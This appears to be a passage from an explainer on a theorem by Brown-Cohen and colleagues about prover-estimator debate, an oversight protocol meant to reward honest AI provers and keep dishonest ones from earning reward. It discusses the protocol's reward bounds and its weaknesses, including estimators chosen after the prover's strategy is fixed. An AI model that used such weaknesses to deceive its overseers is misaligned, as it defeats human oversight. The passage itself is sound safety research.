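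Under these two conditions, an honest prover can expect a positive reward whatever the estimator does. Against a dishonest prover, the estimator can keep the average reward low even if the argument is unstable and nobody can answer the smaller claims. She needs more computing power than the prover, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on how much more. (The first version of their theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which a revision in July 2026 corrects.)

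The limit grows eightfold with each additional claim in a step, so the prover has to divide her argument into only a few parts at a time. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels, so it also shrinks as the argument gets longer. With ρ = 4 and three levels, it is only 1/256. The estimator's errors have to be smaller than that for the reward to distinguish truth from falsehood, and smaller errors require more computing.

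The proof also chooses the estimator after the prover's strategy is fixed, which gives the estimator the same advantage that adversaries had when they trained against a frozen KataGo. It shows that a good enough estimator exists for each prover, but a language model in training would still have to find that estimator's strategy.

The prover loses if every argument for her claim is fragile, even when the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake. In their example of a programmer whose code is under review, the prover has to supply enough tests to make it likely that the code works, even if the estimator has doubts about each test. Working code that nobody can support with such tests would be rejected.
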